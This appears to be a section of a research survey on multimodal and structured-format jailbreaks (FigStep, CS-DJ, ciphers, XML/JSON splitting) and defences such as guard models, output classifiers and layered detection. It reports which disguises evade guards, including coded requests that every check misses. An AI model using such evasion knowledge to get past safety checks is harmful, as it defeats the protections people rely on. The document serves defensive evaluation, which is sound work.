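The two FigStep tests on Claude models differed in at least four ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Azulay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Requests | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini, with success at a score of 0.5 or more | Majority of three models, counting only full compliance |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 5 |
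| Attack success rate | 1% | 45.9% |

The number of attempts explains only part of the gap, because FigStep still succeeded on 33.0% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 on a single attempt. Differences in judging probably don't explain the rest, because a panel that counts only full compliance should usually find fewer successes than a judge that also counts some partial answers as successes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was on the panel that judged its own replies, but it had only one of the three votes.

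The remaining possible explanations are the models and the requests. Different models can produce gaps this large. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, with the same requests, judges and number of attempts, FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 49.1% of those to Qwen3-VL-235B. The requests may matter too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 0.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when Chen and colleagues sent them as plain text, but Azulay and colleagues didn't report a plain-text rate for HarmBench. Haiku might therefore have answered some of the requests counted in its 45.9% without the attack.

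Running both Claude models on both collections with the same judge would settle the question. Until someone does this, "FigStep no longer works on Claude" and "FigStep works on nearly half of requests to Claude" are both too broad.

### JailBreakV-28K and MMJ-Bench

Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences by giving every model the same tests. JailBreakV-28K, from 2024, measures how well models that accept images resist jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues cite its finding that the type of image affects the success rate, which was one reason they studied image features separately. MMJ-Bench, presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, compares defences as well as attacks.

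Both benchmarks are useful for ranking models or attacks under common conditions. But their overall rates don't show which part of an image caused a failure, because each attack changes several things at once. Their attacks also stay fixed while models change. The published rates describe models that are now old, so a claim about current models requires a new run.

### From bare models to products

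Researchers usually test open models without the guard models that a company might add. FigStep's 73% success rate against GLM therefore applies to the model alone. A guard that stopped 90% of the successful attempts would lower the rate to 7.3%, but finding the real figure requires testing the guard on the same attack.

Tests of commercial models are harder to interpret, because the provider may add filters that the researchers can't see. Balakrishnan and colleagues had the filters turned off for their comparison of typed text and images. Chen and colleagues used the ordinary APIs and found some of the blocking only when they checked their logs.

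One variation of CS-DJ replaced the distracting pictures with random noise, and its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was zero. However, the logs show that all 313 requests returned an error or an empty reply, so this rate doesn't measure whether the model would have refused. The logs don't include the provider's reason for blocking the requests.

Blocking by the provider can reverse a comparison. CS-DJ succeeded on 31.6% of requests to Claude with unrelated photographs and 22.0% with pictures that matched the request. But the provider blocked 4.2% of the first group and 41.5% of the second. Among the requests that got through, the attack succeeded 33.0% of the time with unrelated photographs and 37.7% with matching ones. These requests aren't a fair sample either, because the blocking depended on what the researchers sent.

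A finished product may also limit retries or suspend accounts, in which case a best-of-five rate would overstate an attacker's success. But a real attacker can change the attack after each failure, while most of these tests repeat a fixed method. A bare model's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than what a determined attacker would achieve against a product built on it.

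## Defences for images and structured formats

To protect a finished product, a provider can convert images and data files into text and check the text, use a guard model that accepts images, train the model to refuse harmful requests in more formats, or check the answer before the user gets it. The protection these measures provide differs between images, XML and JSON.

| Defence | Images | XML and JSON inputs | Output schemas |
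|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to text, then a text guard | Whatever the conversion picks up | All the words, but not always how they relate | Only if the provider converts the schema too |
| Guard that accepts images | The picture and the typed text together | Read as ordinary text | Only if the guard receives the schema |
| Safety training | Pictures like those in training | Formats like those in training | Only if the schema leaves room to refuse |
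| Output classifier | The answer | The answer | The answer, unless it is too short to judge alone |

A schema is text, so a provider can pass it to any guard. However, guards that audited schemas rarely caught a request split between the schema and the prompt.

### Converting images and markup to text

A text guard can check an image's contents once they have been converted to text. OCR takes little compute and recovers printed words. A vision-language model can write a caption, which covers objects and scenes but adds a model call for every image. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used captions this way to test three text-only models on questions about images.

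A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. If a pancake photograph is captioned "breakfast on a table" and the user types "How do I make this?", nothing in the text the guard receives shows that the question is about pancakes. Giving the captioning model the user's question helps, because the caption can then name the object that "this" refers to.

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ECSO, a defence that uses captions to help the model itself refuse. The model first answers normally, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it is, the model captions the image with the question in mind and answers again from the text alone. This second attempt can draw on refusals the model learned from text, while requests that pass the first check still benefit from the full image. The method needs no new training, but it adds a check to every answer.

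ECSO was built for models that refused harmful requests more reliably in text than in images, which isn't true of every newer model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the Cisco team's jailbreaks less often when they were pictures than when they were typed, so replacing the picture with a transcript might have helped the attacker. Converting images to text would also do little for a model like Gemini 3 Flash, which answered most ciphers even when they were typed. It may be safer to give the transcript only to a guard and let the model keep the picture, but the transcript may then differ from what the model reads in the picture.

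Software can strip the brackets and tags from XML and JSON and leave only the words, a step known as flattening. The earlier JSON example, with "recipe", "pan" and "cake" in separate fields, becomes "recipe pan cake", which a text guard could easily recognise. Flattening takes almost no computation and, unlike OCR, doesn't require inferring characters from an image.

Flattening loses the structure that shows how the words relate. If a café's order file lists "pancake" under "unavailable" and "toast" under "requested", the flattened values read "pancake toast", and a guard might block an order for toast. Keeping the field names would prevent this, but it would also put words back between the pieces of a divided request.

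Some conversions also drop text. Many JSON parsers keep only the last value when a field name appears twice, and many XML parsers discard comments, but a model given the original file reads everything. A provider can avoid this mismatch by giving the model the converted version instead, if the application doesn't need the original.

A language model can instead rewrite the structured request in ordinary sentences, which preserves more of the relationships between fields. The closest evidence comes from Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas, who found that safety judges caught more attacks after a model had written out the ordinary language in them, though those attacks were disguised as programs rather than data files. Rewriting requires another model call, and the rewriting model may miss the same disguise that the guard misses.

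### Guard models that accept images

Screening methods that use little compute can't replace a guard that interprets the picture. Chen and colleagues found that file size and a measure of visual detail didn't reliably separate the pieces of attack images from ordinary photographs.

Guards that accept images have become much more common. *Protect* (2025) compared guards on text alone because it found too few multimodal ones to compare. It did include Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and accepts text with several images. The model could therefore, in principle, piece together a request split across images.

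A guard may have to judge three different things. Under the pancake ban, a photograph of a pancake is harmless by itself, the photograph with "How do I make this?" is a forbidden request, and the reply may be either a recipe or a refusal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, tested guards on requests, images and answers, and reported F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

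Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. The table gives average scores on existing benchmarks for five of the guards.

| Average F1 | Images and requests (5 tests) | Answers about images (2 tests) | Text only (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 25.2% | 37.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.3% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
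| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 68.2% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 78.0% | 62.8% | 80.6% |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 80.6% | 77.7% | 83.7% |

The two Llama Guards were not far behind the others on text but did much worse with images. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored zero on two of the five input tests. Those two tests appear to contain pictures without a request, which it may not have been designed to judge. Without them, its average rises to 42.0% and Llama Guard 4's to 55.7%, still far below GuardReasoner-VL's 86.8%. *PGuard* (2026) also reports a low average of 47.4% for Llama Guard 4 on multimodal requests.

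Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained SafeAtlas Guard themselves. It gives each item a risk score, and they set the cut-off for "unsafe" on each benchmark's validation data where they could. Guards that return only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be adjusted this way, which may explain some of SafeAtlas Guard's lead. The team also used three existing guards to label training data and found that they frequently disagreed about the same request or answer.

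Those benchmarks contain mostly undisguised harmful material. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also included jailbreaks and tested 15 models as guards. Some were general models told to act as a guard, and others had special training. The first three columns below show how often each guard detected an attack. CipherChat is a collection of harmful requests typed in codes such as Morse. The last column shows how often each guard raised a false alarm on harmless pictures. The researchers paired these pictures with typed instructions taken from image jailbreaks, such as a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown.

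| Share flagged | FigStep | Multi-Modal Linkage | CipherChat | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 93% | 100% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 95% | 99% | 25% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 75% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 67% | 0% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 | 78% | 43% | 41% | 46% |

MultiGuard's perfect scores on the image attacks are weak evidence that it can recognise harmful content, because it also flagged 84% of the harmless pictures and 79% of the blank images that the researchers substituted for harmful ones. OmniGuard rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the disguised images.

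Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5, both general models without guard training, were the best of these at recognising disguises. This fits the argument that an input guard has to be able to decode whatever the protected model can. Using MiMo-V2.5 as a guard would take a lot of compute, because it has 311 billion parameters and a provider would have to run it on every request as well as the main model.

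Even Gemini and MiMo had trouble with requests whose image and text are each harmless but become harmful when combined. On one collection of such requests, Gemini caught 71% and MiMo 58%. The average for all the guards was 39%.

The benchmark has no collection devoted to XML or JSON wrapping, so a guard's score on CipherChat is only a rough guide to how it would handle prompts wrapped in those formats.

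The false alarms came from wording chosen to resemble an attack, so ordinary users would trigger far fewer. Gemini and MiMo correctly allowed 98% and 99% of general questions about images, respectively. Small error rates still matter when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day, 100 of them with harmful requests. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would stop 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Attackers can also cause false alarms deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies a way to make guards classify safe inputs as unsafe, with Llama Guard 3 Vision among its targets.

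Some newer guards use the protected model's internal activations instead of processing the image separately. PGuard uses them after the model has combined the image with the text. Built on Qwen3.5-9B, it had an average F1 of 74.1% on multimodal requests, compared with 63.8% for HiddenDetect, an older method. Such a guard avoids the mismatch between what OCR extracts and what the model reads, but only someone with access to the model's internals can install it.

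### Safety training with images and structured prompts

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, by Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, introduced VLGuard in 2024, an early dataset for teaching vision-language models to refuse harmful requests with images. It contains about 3,000 examples, of which 43% are unsafe by Wang, Chen and colleagues' count. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse any request that includes an image. VLGuard was tested on models that are now old, so the results show that the approach can work but not how well it protects current models.

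*Omni-UBench* provides more recent evidence on how such training generalises. The study fine-tuned three general models to act as guards, using harmful and harmless examples in text, images and audio. The models learned to label requests rather than refuse them, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal training.

| Share flagged | Qwen3-Omni-30B before | Qwen3-Omni-30B after | MiniCPM-o-4.5 before | MiniCPM-o-4.5 after |
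|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Modal Linkage | 21% | 63% | 0% | 94% |
| CipherChat | 44% | 50% | 2% | 19% |
| Harmful images alone | 91% | 97% | 80% | 91% |
| Harmful video alone | 13% | 46% | 15% | 51% |
| Harmless pictures with jailbreak-like wording | 25% | 47% | 4% | 19% |

Training greatly improved the first two models' detection of disguised images but did much less for typed codes. The third model, Phi-4-Multimodal, by contrast, improved from 42% to 100% on typed codes but only from 0% to 21% on disguised images.

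The fourth row covers video, which was not in the training data. Both models improved substantially on it but still missed about half of the harmful videos. Training on other formats therefore helped with video, but not enough to make video examples unnecessary.

The last row shows that both models also raised many more false alarms on harmless pictures, even though their training included harmless examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that guards trained to reason about safety, or trained with reinforcement learning, also failed to combine good detection with few false alarms.

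Studies that train models on harmful XML or JSON requests seem to be rare. The closest are the small pilot with multiple-choice questions and the work on programming grammars. A provider could extend the approach to data formats by writing both harmful and harmless requests in each format, so that the model learns to respond to the content rather than the format. However, nested structures can vary endlessly, and the invented languages in *StructTransform* show that attackers can also create new formats.

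### Checking the answer

An output classifier has an advantage over every input check because the model usually answers in ordinary text, whether the request was a photograph, a riddle or an XML file. A user who asks for a pancake recipe in a row of symbols still wants a recipe they can read.

Azulay and colleagues tested a small guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, on replies obtained with their visual cipher, and it caught most of the harmful ones. They attribute the misses partly to the guard's size and partly to their own judges, which may have marked some harmless replies as harmful.

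The test was probably easier for the guard than real use would be. The attack told the model to write out the decoded request before answering it, so the guard received the request in plain words along with the answer. An attacker could leave that step out, though the model might misread the symbols more often. The researchers also counted a reply as flagged if the guard labelled it "unsafe" or "controversial". The test included only refusals and fully harmful replies, so it doesn't show how often the guard would block ordinary, harmless answers.

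Readable text doesn't guarantee detection either. In tests by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a much larger 8-billion-parameter guard from the same family had an F1 of about 86% on one collection of text answers. On another, its F1 was 64% or 70%, depending on whether borderline labels counted as unsafe.

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which checked both inputs and outputs, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that a newer system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computation of an exchange classifier that examined everything. It screens every exchange with a check that needs little computation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and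 the classifiers concentrate on a few subjects, chiefly chemical and biological weapons. A classifier for every kind of forbidden request would probably raise more false alarms.

Attackers can respond by disguising the answer too, as they did in Anthropic's tests, but they then have to decode it, and it may be less accurate.

Checking also delays the answer if the user sees nothing until the model has finished and the guard has checked the complete text. A streaming guard such as PGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids most of this delay by checking the text as the model writes it, but the user may already have read the beginning of a harmful answer when the guard stops it.

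Some answers are harmful only in context. "200 grams, two, 300 millilitres" could be part of a pancake recipe or a list of laboratory supplies, and the letter B, chosen under a strict schema, means nothing without the question. An exchange classifier receives both the question and the answer, but if the question is in a picture, the classifier must also interpret the picture, which raises the same difficulties as checking inputs. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard that judges the typed request, the image and the response together.

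Models that reason before answering may give a guard more evidence, because their reasoning often puts a disguised request into words. GuardTrace-VL judges the question, the reasoning and the answer together. On its researchers' own benchmark, it averaged an F1 of 93.1%, compared with 88.9% for GPT-5 used as a guard. A provider needs access to the reasoning to use this method.

### A worked example of layered detection

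Suppose the provider with the pancake ban tests three checks on 1,000 disguised requests that the model would otherwise answer. OCR with a text guard catches 60% of them, a guard that accepts images catches 70%, and an output classifier catches 80%. These rates are hypothetical.

The miss rates are 40%, 30% and 20%. Multiplying them gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, so only 24 of the 1,000 requests should get past all three checks. But the multiplication is correct only if the checks fail independently. The general formula is

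P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed) × P(third misses, given that both missed)

Now suppose that 100 of the requests are written in a code that none of the checks can decode, and ask for the answer in the same code. All three checks miss all 100. To have the same overall rates as before, they must catch a larger share of the other 900.

| | Caught among 900 ordinary disguises | Caught among 100 coded requests | Overall |
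|---|---|---|---|
| OCR and text guard | 600 | 0 | 60% |
| Guard that accepts images | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Output classifier | 800 | 0 | 80% |

If the checks fail independently on the 900 ordinary disguises, all three miss about 7 of them (900 × 300/900 × 200/900 × 100/900). They also all miss the 100 coded requests, which brings the total to about 107. That is more than four times the 24 predicted, although each check has the same score as before. Once an attacker discovers the code, every later request can use it, and the three checks will catch none of them.

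Real guards can share a blind spot like this. GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard each come in two sizes, and all four models are fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Omni family. None of the four detected anything on CipherChat, so running them together would have been no better than running one. The 7-billion-parameter base model also detected nothing. The 3-billion-parameter base model flagged 79%, but it also flagged 93% of a set of harmless questions about images, so it probably wasn't decoding the prompts.

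Checks that use different information are less likely to fail together, so an output classifier adds more to an image guard than a second image guard from the same family would, at least when the answers are in plain language. To measure how much a layer adds, a provider has to run all the layers on the same attacks and count the requests that get past every one.

False alarms also add up. If the three checks independently flag 1%, 2% and 0.5% of harmless requests, together they block about 3.5% of them (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995). One way to reduce this is to use the checks that need little compute only to decide which requests need a closer look, as Anthropic's newer system does.

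### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

Developers publish some safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship model, released in September. The results from the card described here are OpenAI's own.

OpenAI's image tests measure how often the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and pictures. OpenAI says Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI introduced these tests with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and doesn't say in the section on vision whether they include typographic images, ciphers or replaced objects. Improvement on these tests may therefore not extend to the newer visual attacks.

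The card also reports high refusal rates on jailbreaks written by other AI models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker model that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data, so they test generalisation better than familiar attacks would. OpenAI groups the prompts by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) rather than by format, so the results don't show how Astra handles requests in XML or JSON.

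A third set of tests, relevant to fake settings files, measures whether users can override instructions from the system or the developer. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. OpenAI considers these tests saturated, so they can no longer show much difference between strong models.

According to the card, Astra is also less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests. That claim covers requests in general, so Astra could still refuse too many harmless images.

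OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so an attacker would face more protection than the results reflect. In one test, attackers could read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts, which is best-of-k scoring from the defender's side. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in its training.
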